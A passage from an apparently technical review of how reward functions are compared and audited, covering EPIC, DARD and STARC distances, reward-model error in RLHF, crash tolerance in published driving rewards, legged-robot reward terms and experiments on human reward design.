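Here a is the action, S, A and S′ are randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over those draws. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts the discounted overall average. A high potential at s lowers the reward for leaving s and the average for leaving s by equal amounts, so the two effects cancel.

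The method then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution, and turns it into the Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 only when one canonical reward equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. It is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

The two-state example shows the cancellation. With all four moves equally likely, the average potential-based reward is 5 for leaving A, −5 for leaving B, and 0 overall. The canonical value of moving from A to B is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. Under the original reward, all three averages are 0.5, and the canonical value of the same move is 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5. The other three moves also match, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0. After conversion, the reward with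 the one-sided bonus has a correlation of 0.31 with the original, which gives a distance of 0.59. Without the conversion, the harmless potential-based change and the harmful one-sided bonus would be nearly the same distance from the original, at 0.38 and 0.42.

Another way to compare two rewards is to train a policy on each and observe its behavior. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad policy may result from poor training rather than a bad reward. It can also miss real differences. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that prefers A to C and C to B. Both policies go to A, so nobody notices the error until A becomes unreachable and the robot heads for C. In one of their grid examples, two rewards have the same best policy if the robot moves reliably but different ones if it sometimes slips, and the EPIC distance between them is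 0.27.

To test whether the distance predicts the quality of a trained policy, they used PointMaze, a simulation in which a point must get around a wall to a goal. They learned one reward with each of four methods, designed a fifth reward to make the distance misleading, and trained nine policies on each reward. They scored the policies on the true reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

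| Training reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
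| "Mirage", designed to fool the distance | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance clearly separates good rewards from bad ones, including in the maze not used in the comparison. It is less useful for measuring how bad a reward is, since distances of 0.40 and 0.89 correspond to almost the same return. The sample is also small, with five rewards in one simple task.

Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The distance of 0.40 was measured with a coverage distribution that mixed random and expert behaviour. With random behaviour alone the distance was 0.017, and with expert behaviour alone it was below 0.0001, because the expert almost never goes near that state. An auditor who sampled only good behaviour would have concluded that the two rewards were practically identical.

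The same dependence appears in the guarantee that Gleave and colleagues prove. Regret is the return lost, according to the true reward, by using the best policy for the other reward. It is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward and K is a number large enough that no transition is more than K times as common under the two best policies as in the coverage distribution. If the sample leaves out a transition that one of these policies uses, no K is large enough and the guarantee disappears. If the sample covers everything evenly, K may have to be as large as the number of possible transitions, which is 40,000 in a 10 × 10 grid with four actions. The bound proves that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it would rarely reassure anyone about a distance of 0.03.

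### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC pairs states at random when it computes its averages, so it needs a reward value for a jump from any state to any other. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, count at least 10,000 such transitions in a 10 × 10 grid, while a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

Scoring impossible transitions is only odd for a hand-written formula, but it is a serious problem for a learned reward because nothing in the training data constrains those scores. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's two steps but draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves, so nearly all the transitions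 it scores could occur.

They tested both distances, EPIC and DARD, in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers between moving balls, they wrote a reward that was correct for every possible move and random for impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC, and policies trained on it did well. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, they compared two learned rewards. Policies earned a return of 82.3 when trained on a reward fitted to labels and 32.8 when trained on one fitted to comparisons. The worse reward was closer to the true reward under EPIC (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly, at 0.050 for the better reward and 0.064 for the worse one, but no one could have inferred from so small a gap that the return would fall by more than half.

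DARD needs a good model of the environment and assumes that the environment will stay the same after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it does badly where neighbouring transitions have similar rewards, for example when a robot takes tiny steps and the reward is its distance from a goal. In such cases, DARD compares mostly noise. This restriction matters because many robot rewards have this smooth form.

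Auditors often have only a small sample of transitions, so Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the canonical form to help it tolerate gaps in the sample. In simulations, games and medical records, the resulting distance was better than EPIC and DARD at recognising which rewards came from the same agent. This is useful for grouping rewards, but it is a different test from predicting a policy's quality.

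### What STARC proves

A small EPIC distance implies low regret, given enough coverage, but a large one does not necessarily mean that anything has changed. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove in *STARC* that some pairs of rewards have a nonzero EPIC distance even though they rank policies identically in every environment.

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances between reward functions. It is based on the result that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 4 for one and 0 for the other has the same average as a reward of 2 for each.

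A STARC distance removes shaping and redistribution from each reward, divides by the reward's size, and measures how far apart the results are. One way to do the removal is to fix any policy, such as random behaviour, and compute

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the return that the fixed policy earns from state s, and the average is over the states S′ to which the action can lead. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

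Skalse and colleagues then bound regret from both sides. Suppose a team moves from one policy to another that the second reward rates at least as highly. The worst-case regret is the most that such a move can lose according to the first reward. For a STARC distance d,

L · range · d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U · range · d

where the range is the gap between the best and worst possible returns under the first reward, and L and U are positive constants for the environment. A small distance therefore guarantees low regret, and a large distance guarantees that some switch of policy would be costly. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Where the hackability theorem gives a yes or no, this puts a number on the disagreement.

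The experiments support the theory in small environments. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. When they kept EPIC's canonical form but changed how they measured size and distance, which looks like a minor change, the correlation dropped to 0.052.

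In large environments, nobody can compute the distance exactly. Skalse and colleagues estimated it by sampling in Reacher, using a scale on which opposite rewards are 2 apart. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with an added second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. These estimates are in the right order, so they can rank candidates, but they could mislead a team checking whether its goal had changed, because the estimate for an unchanged goal was far from 0.

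Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing V requires repeated estimation and can take about as much compute as training a policy, which these distances were supposed to avoid. Skalse and colleagues say their distances take little compute to calculate, which seems fair for small environments and rough estimates.

### Distances between successive versions

Repeatedly revising a reward may not bring it closer to an ideal one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested four methods for improving a reward over several rounds. After each round, it measured the EPIC distance between the best reward so far and the benchmark's own reward. On MT10, a set of ten robot manipulation tasks, the average distance rose slightly for every method over five rounds. It fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10.

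Closeness did not predict success either. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on MT10 and 0.08 on a set of simulated movement tasks, though it reached −0.4 and 0.4 on individual tasks.

This result is compatible with the PointMaze result, although the two seem to conflict. The guarantees concern distances close to zero and are little help in judging which of two distant rewards is better. A revised reward can also perform better because it is easier to learn from, which EPIC ignores by design. The transitions were also sampled from a competent policy, and Mirage shows how much such a sample can miss. A distance can help an auditor confirm that an edit changed nothing, but it is a poor measure of progress.

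### Rewriting a reward in a simpler form

If many tables express the same goal, one may be easier to read than the rest. To find it, Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, train a small model to choose a potential that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible by some measure. One measure favours rewards that are mostly near zero, so that a reader has few entries to study. Another favours rewards that change little from one step to the next.

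In the two-state example, the average absolute reward is 5 in the potential-based table and 0.5 in the original. The search can reduce it to 0.26 with a table that gives −0.53 for staying in A, 0.53 for staying in B and 0 for moving. This table ranks policies the same way and is arguably the clearest of the three, because it contains only the preference for B.

Jenner and Gleave tried this on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal square. They added shaping terms based on various potentials, including random ones, and the search recovered something close to the original reward each time. The search also worked for a reward that favoured a particular path.

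Simplification worked less well on learned rewards. On the same grids, a reward learned from comparisons stayed noisy, and one learned from demonstrations was even further from the true reward. In mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the simplified rewards were considerably easier to read but still noisy. Since the search successfully removes shaping when shaping is the only complication, Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise is probably real error in the learned reward. This helps an auditor judge whether a confusing plot reflects a mistake or harmless shaping.

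The method only needs to query the reward, so it works on a neural network as well as on a formula. It has two drawbacks for a reward with many terms. It simplifies the total, so the result no longer shows what each term contributed. Shaping also affects how easily a policy learns, so training a robot on the simplified reward may produce different behavior from training it on the original, even though the two rewards are equivalent.

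### Low error and high regret

Developers usually judge a learned reward by its error on data like its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that low error of this kind does not guarantee low regret, because training a policy changes which outputs occur.

Suppose a chatbot's answers should get scores between 0 and 1. A reward model scores them all correctly except for one kind, which should get 0 but gets 2. This kind makes up 1 in 10,000 answers in the data, so the average error is 0.0002. But a policy that maximises the learned score gives this kind of answer every time, and earns a true score of 0 when it could have earned 1.

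The drift penalty in standard RLHF limits the damage. If it has weight β, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where p(y) is its probability under the starting model and r(y) is its score. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this formula to argue that developers should weight a reward model's errors by how often the final policy will meet them. In the example, if the starting model gives the bad answer with probability 1 in 10,000, a β of 1 keeps its share below 0.1%. A β of 0.1 raises it to at least 68%. The reward model and its measured error are the same in both cases.

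One remedy is to retrain the reward model during the run. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is likely to produce, and reports clear gains over baseline methods in summarisation and chat. The reward then changes during training, so an auditor would have to ask for every version.

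A reward model's accuracy also doesn't determine how fast a policy improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with a reward model that orders every pair of outputs correctly can raise the true reward much more slowly than training with one that gets most pairs wrong. This happens when the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the policy currently produces, which leaves little difference in score for the policy to learn from.

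### What equivalence means for language reward models

When a language model writes one answer to one prompt and receives one score, there is no later state whose potential could matter. Shaping then only subtracts Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer to that prompt. This changes nothing in RLHF, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average, and the formula above multiplies every answer's unnormalized probability by the same factor, which normalization cancels.

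Scaling matters more here than in robotics. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who swaps in a reward model with a wider range of scores loosens the limit on drift even if β stays the same. Two reward models can also rank answers identically without being equivalent. Suppose one scores three answers 0, 1 and 2, and the other scores them 0, 1 and 10. Always giving the middle answer scores 1 under both models, while tossing a coin between the other two averages 1 under the first and 5 under the second.

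Anyone comparing two reward models therefore has to remove the constants before computing a correlation. For example, one model scores two answers to a first prompt 2 and 1, and two answers to a second prompt 5 and 4. Another model scores the same answers 2 and 1, then −3 and −4. The correlation across all four answers is −0.87, which suggests that the models nearly oppose each other. Subtracting each model's average score for each prompt raises the correlation to exactly 1.

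In practice the constants aren't random. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) shows that a linear model can use the prompt alone to predict the average score of a given language model's answers. The paper attributes this to developers building reward models from pretrained language models, since the training objective doesn't require it. A higher average on one set of prompts than on another is still weak evidence that the answers are better.

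*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) avoids the problem by using a single prompt, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It has each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, then compares how the models rank the tokens they share. The scores differ greatly in scale and range. The rankings all correlate positively, but some correlate much more strongly than others, and reward models of similar size, or with the same developer or underlying language model, tend to agree more. Two reward models with different training data may therefore share a bias that neither developer introduced. Rank correlation ignores constants and scale, as a comparison of this kind should, but it also ignores the size of the gaps between answers. One-word answers to one question also cover very little of what a reward model has to score.

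## Reviews of published reward functions for robots and self-driving cars

An auditor can find some serious faults in a reward function without training anything, by adding up the reward it would give a few imagined runs. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* to review research on teaching cars to drive. They collected 19 papers from 2017 to 2020, including every one they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They arbitrarily chose 10 for close study and wrote to the authors to fill in missing details.

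They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five indicates a problem with the reward, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of driving, as well as good outcomes, without any guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping. None of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
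| Preference order | Can a clearly worse trip score higher than a better one? | Yes in 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes does the reward accept in exchange for successful trips? | Too many in 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Has a trained car learned a bad habit that the reward encourages? | One known case |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward ignore an outcome that matters? | Yes in 10 of 10 |
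| Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome? | No count given |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the car drove well? | Yes in all 8 cases where the authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the problem? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms mostly reward habits that usually go with good driving. They include penalties for changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead, and having the turn signal on. A penalty on lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The one known loophole came from a term of this kind. A team training a car for a racing game reported that the car didn't take the best path, partly because the reward kept it near the centre of the track.

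The two checks on crashes are mostly arithmetic, but the test for missing attributes involves more judgement. Knox and colleagues based it on their own list of what matters in driving, which includes fuel, wear on the car and the passengers' experience, and they call the exercise highly subjective.

### From weights to an acceptable crash rate

Knox and colleagues imagined three trips. In the first, the car reaches its destination; in the second, it drives well until it crashes halfway; and in the third, it never leaves its parking space. Most people would presumably rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last.

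In 2018, Isele and colleagues published a reward function for crossing intersections. It subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Crashing halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that stays put until the 20-second time limit earns −1, so the function correctly ranks waiting below crossing and above crashing.

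The same totals show how many crashes the reward will accept. Driving and staying parked score equally when

successful trips per crash = (parked − crash) / (success − parked)

The break-even ratio here is 9.1 / 1.8, or about 5.1 completed crossings per crash. A car that completes six crossings for every crash therefore earns more reward by driving than by staying parked. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even point is one collision every 0.11 km.

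Only one other reward ranked the three trips correctly, and its break-even point was one collision every 1.02 km. (The article prints a total of −515.71 for the crash under this reward, but the 1.02 km matches the formula's result of −2,342.) Knox and colleagues estimate that even under this reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States would count as acceptable.

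The other seven rewards give the crash a higher score than staying parked. They include the 2019 rewards by Chen and colleagues and by Min and colleagues, and the 2017 reward published with the CARLA driving simulator.

| Reward | Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
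| Min and colleagues | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| CARLA | up to 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The first three rewards all have a collision penalty of 10 points. Under Chen and colleagues' reward, however, a car at the ideal speed earns almost 5 points every tenth of a second, so the penalty equals about 0.2 seconds of driving at that speed. A reader can't see this from the penalty alone. In CARLA's reward, the car earns 1 point for a metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points for being wrecked, which is equivalent to a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The main deterrent to crashing there is that it ends the run, so the car can't earn any more points.

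Under these seven rewards, a car that crashed halfway through every trip would score higher than one that stayed parked. This fault matters when the car can't yet drive safely. It doesn't mean that a car trained on such a reward would crash on purpose, since arriving scores about twice as much as crashing.

One defence of small collision penalties is that a large penalty may teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually to its proper value during training. To calculate their figures, they assumed a trip of 1 km when they had no better information, and they ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. They expect other reasonable assumptions to change the numbers but not the overall result, which seems right given how large the gaps are. However, one of the nine rewards was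 for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

### What the papers left out

The break-even point depends on the time limit as well as the reward formula. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 when something blocked the car's view of the intersection. A car that stays parked then loses 3 points, and if a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the break-even point falls from 5.1 successful trips per crash to 1.9. Crossing can therefore score better than staying parked at a much higher crash rate, although none of the reward's weights has changed.

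Only one of the 10 papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end a run. Knox and colleagues had to ask for the missing details of the others. Of the eight closely studied papers that used reward shaping, only three reported the total reward their trained cars earned. That figure would help a reader tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from the training.

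The papers also say little about how their authors chose the weights. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, report a survey of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. This is consistent with Ishihara and colleagues' suspicion about unreported tuning. A published formula is usually the last of many versions, and readers rarely learn which faults the earlier ones produced.

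Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms need no weights and anyone can dispute a price. Some outcomes already have prices. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure it uses to weigh small changes in the risk of death. Other outcomes, such as frightening a passenger, are harder to price.

### A walking robot's reward, term by term

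Rewards for walking robots tend to have more terms. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, say that no general rules exist for choosing them. Their list of commonly used quantities has 11 entries, from errors in speed to joint torque. Designers often penalise joint acceleration to prevent jitter, and reward the time feet spend in the air to stop the robot dragging them.

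Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a typical example in *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning*. They trained a simulated six-legged robot with 18 joints, and the table shows the 12 reward terms they used throughout training. The program also multiplies each term's scale by the length of a time step, which doesn't affect the scales' relative sizes.

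| Term | Scale | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | 1 | Match the commanded speed |
| Turning speed | 0.8 | Match the commanded turn |
| Vertical speed | 2 | Stop the body bouncing |
| Roll and pitch speed | 0.05 | Stop the body rocking |
| Body height | 0.2 | Stay near a target height |
| Joint torque | 0.00001 | Limit effort |
| Joint acceleration | 0.00000025 | Prevent jerky movement |
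| Change in action | 0.01 | Prevent sudden changes of command |
| Collisions | 0.1 | Keep the robot from hitting things |
| Torque above limit | 0.01 | Protect the motors |
| Joint speed above limit | 0.1 | Protect the joints |
| Contact force above limit | 0.02 | Prevent hard impacts |

The largest scale is 8 million times the smallest. Much of this range comes from units. A body might bounce at a few tenths of a metre per second, while a joint that reverses from 10 to −10 radians per second within one 0.02-second control step accelerates at 1,000 radians per second squared.

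The term with the smallest scale doesn't necessarily have the least influence. The penalty on excess torque has a scale 40,000 times larger than the one on acceleration, but it is zero for any gait that stays within the torque limit. It therefore can't affect which of two such gaits gets the higher reward, while the acceleration penalty can.

The strength of the acceleration penalty depends on whether the program takes a square root. The printed formula squares the 18 joint accelerations, adds them and takes the square root of the sum. If every joint accelerates at 1,000 radians per second squared, the result is about 4,243 and the penalty is 0.001, which is negligible next to the 1.8 points available for following commands. Designers often leave out the square root, which would make the result 18 million and the penalty 4.5, more than the robot could earn for following commands. A reader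 who has only the paper can't be sure which version ran.

The table's formulas for matching speed also appear to be missing a minus sign, because as written they give larger rewards for larger errors. The text mentions a bonus for stride duration that the table doesn't list. Five of the penalty scales, including the two smallest, match those in an earlier team's reward for a four-legged robot, so Li and colleagues may have reused them rather than choosing them for a six-legged robot.

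### Replacing terms with a learned style score

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) tried to get rid of lists of reward terms. They kept two terms for following speed and turning commands, and replaced 13 others with a single score for how much the robot moved like a dog. They used 4.5 seconds of motion recordings from a German Shepherd.

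The score comes from a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell two kinds of movement apart. It looks at the robot's state before and after a time step, and training pushes its output D towards 1 for the dog's movements and −1 for the robot's. The style reward is

style = max(0, 1 − 0.25·(D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 when the discriminator's output D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. The total reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times the reward for following commands. The policy and the discriminator train together, so as the robot's movements become more dog-like, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

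Escontrela and colleagues compared this reward with the full list of 15 terms, which they took from Rudin and colleagues, and with the two command terms alone. Across four speeds, energy use per unit of weight and distance was 0.93 to 1.12 with the style score, 1.37 to 1.54 with the full list, and 5.2 to 14.0 with only the command terms. The style score and the full list followed speed commands about equally well. The command terms alone followed them best, but the simulated robot moved by vibrating its legs so violently that the team didn't risk trying the policy on real hardware. A reader would have been least likely to predict this behaviour from the reward, although it was the shortest and most readable of the three.

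The style score makes the designer's intention easier to grasp, because anyone can watch a recording of a dog, but it is harder to tell what the score penalises. A reader of the old list could see that it discouraged excessive torque and hard impacts, whereas the discriminator discourages these only if they make the movement look different from the dog's. The discriminator also changes during training, so an auditor would need saved copies of it as well as the recordings and the formula.

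Li and colleagues used the same method but recorded the robot itself instead of an animal. They first trained it on flat ground with the 12 terms above and four more that specified its gait, which had scales between 2 and 10. They then recorded 9.6 seconds of its walking and trained a discriminator on the recording. The discriminator's score replaced the four gait terms on rough ground.

A real four-legged robot made five attempts at each of three step heights. With the 12 basic terms alone, it succeeded on 60% of attempts at 10 cm steps and 40% at 15 and 20 cm. Adding the gait terms lowered this to 20%, 0% and 0%, while adding the learned score instead raised it to 100% at every height. With so few attempts, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the last two versions is large. The gait terms probably rewarded foot movements that suit flat ground but not stairs.

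The second reward has 13 terms instead of 16, but it still depends on the gait terms it replaced. Those terms shaped the recorded walk that the discriminator learned from, so an auditor would have to read the first reward as well to understand the second.

### Replacing terms with constraints

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that many reward terms are meant as limits. A designer who penalises foot slip usually wants it to stay below some level and doesn't care about reducing it further. They therefore kept three rewards, for following commands, low torque and smooth action, and turned everything else into 11 constraints. For example, the body may touch the ground or itself in at most 2.5% of steps, and the feet of a four-legged robot may slip at no more than 0.2 metres per second on average.

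Kim and colleagues trained seven simulated robots this way, six with four legs and one with two, weighing between 11 and 135 kg. Of the three reward weights, they changed only the one on torque. They also adjusted some limits to suit the robots' size and shape, and set the two-legged robot's hip range by hand after watching videos of it.

Kim and colleagues compared their version with constraints to a 12-term reward that they had tuned carefully for a robot called Raibo. When they used the same weights for Anymal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs, it followed commands poorly and its legs strayed far from their normal position. The 12-term reward included a penalty for this leg movement, but the penalty was too small to matter on Anymal C because the sizes of the terms had changed with the robot. The version with constraints transferred well. On Raibo, the 12-term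 reward initially followed commands more accurately, with an average error of 0.36 against 0.50, but Kim and colleagues nearly eliminated this difference by changing the formula for the command reward.

In a smaller example, the researchers tried to eliminate body contact, foot slip and a wrong gait in a walking robot. Using penalties took nine rounds of tuning and ended with weights of 10,000, 1,000 and 10,000. Using constraints took three rounds, with limits of 0.025, 0.1 metres per second and 0.025. The same team tuned both versions on a single example, so the saving in effort may not be typical, but the limits are easier to interpret than the weights.

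Even so, a limit doesn't fully determine what the robot does. For each constraint, the training program adds

log(limit − cost) / t

to the quantity it maximises, where the cost measures what the constraint restricts and t is a setting that the designer chooses. The slope of this expression is 1 / (t × margin), where the margin is the distance left before the limit. A constraint therefore acts like a penalty whose weight grows as the robot approaches the limit. With t = 100, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.1 and 1 at a margin of 0.01.

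Raising t brought the robot closer to its limits. With the limit on foot slip fixed at 0.2 metres per second, Raibo's feet slipped at an average of 0.07 metres per second when t was 10, 0.15 when it was 100 and 0.20 when it was 1,000. At the highest setting, the robot also broke the limit on unwanted body movement. Kim and colleagues used t = 100 for every robot, so nobody had to retune it, but an auditor who saw only the limits would not know how cautiously the robot would keep to them. Some limits are also harder to interpret physically. The one on body movement applies to an average of a speed in metres per second and two rotation speeds in radians per second, and the team set it by looking at training logs.

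Ishihara and colleagues trained a robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs to stand up, using only constraints and no reward. Each leg must end close to its target position, the body must end level and never touch the floor, the robot must not fall, and its hips must turn no faster than 2 radians per second. The training program gives each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which it raises while the robot violates the constraint and lowers once the robot satisfies it.

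This robot stood up, while policies trained on five hand-written rewards didn't reach the target pose. The comparison is weak evidence against rewards in general, because each of the five had only a pose term and a penalty for falling. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that every reward would fail.

The list of constraints is easy to read, but the multipliers that weight them exist only in the training run. This may be a small loss, because the multipliers are useful evidence. If the training log shows that a multiplier had fallen to zero by the end, its constraint no longer affected training, which a hand-written weight cannot show.

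### Rewards written by language models

Another way to save effort is to let a language model write the reward. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated task and a description of the goal, and asked it to write several reward functions as code. Their system trained a policy on each one, then gave the model feedback on how well the policies had done and how the value of each reward term had changed during training. The model used this feedback to write improved versions. The final rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

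The rewards GPT-4 generates are ordinary code with named terms, so they are easier to read than a discriminator. But the method automates the trial and error that Knox and colleagues criticise, and it selects rewards for how well the trained policy performs, not for how easy they are to understand. Ma and colleagues found that most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and that a few correlated negatively while producing better policies. Someone who knows the usual reward for a task would therefore have to study the generated code afresh. The feedback that the system gives GPT-4 would help, since it records how each term behaved during training, information that published papers often leave out.

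## Experiments on reward design and on explaining agents by reward term

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied trial and error directly by watching 30 people design a reward function for a task small enough that the researchers could compute the right answer. The participants came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had used or researched reinforcement learning or had passed a course that covered it in depth.

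In the task, called Hungry Thirsty, a simulated agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward function consists of four numbers, which are the agent's rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. Participants had an hour to choose these numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents as they went.

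One correct answer is to give 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent. Booth and colleagues then computed the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it avoided hunger as well as any policy could. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so 53% of these experts had written a reward that favours the wrong behaviour in at least one layout.

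One participant set the reward to −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. A hungry agent that stays by the water earns 0.5 on most steps. Eating raises this to 1 until the agent gets thirsty, which takes about ten steps on average, so a meal gains about 5 points. On the thirsty walk back, the agent earns −0.05 per step instead of 0.5, so a nine-step walk loses about 5 points. The agent may well also get thirsty before it reaches the food. On average the trip lowers the total reward, so the best policy is to stay by the water and go hungry. If the walk takes three steps, it loses less than 2 points and the agent goes to eat.

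The mistake usually came from treating the reward as a rating of each state. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked the four states from best to worst and chose numbers to match, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Knox recommends rewards whose totals have a plain meaning. For example, if a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, the total is the negative of the time taken. This advice is harder to follow when the reward has a dozen terms in different units.

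### Overfitting to a learning algorithm

Designers who judge a reward by training a policy on it may end up with a reward that suits only one training method. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again. The rank correlation was 0.11 between two learning rates and 0.04 to 0.12 between pairs of discount factors. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms, the correlation between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

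These correlations probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a given reward, which isn't overfitting. Chance differences between training runs also lower a correlation. For example, one reward produced about 232,000 steps without hunger, out of a possible million, under the DDQN algorithm and about 100 under A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test with 30 runs, the gap shrank but was still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

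They also checked whether participants had overfitted their rewards, by training agents with three standard algorithms on every reward each person had tried. They counted a final choice as overfitted if another reward the same person had tried beat it by more than 20,000 steps on at least one algorithm. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted by this definition. One had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031.

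The definition is rather broad. Participants tried about four rewards each, and a final choice met the definition unless it came close to the best of them on all three algorithms. Someone who chose at random would often have met it too. The test also left out the algorithm and settings that each participant had used. The test is good evidence that people discard better rewards during trial and error, but weaker evidence that they do so because the final reward suits their own algorithm.

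Booth and colleagues suggest that designers write two versions of the reward, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn. An auditor could then read the first version as a statement of purpose and check the second for side effects.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

Outside such small tasks, there is usually no correct reward to compare with, which rules out EPIC and similar distances. But someone who knows the task can often say which of two runs went better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to compute what they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run, and the coefficient measures how far a reward and a person agree when they rank the same trajectories:

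coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

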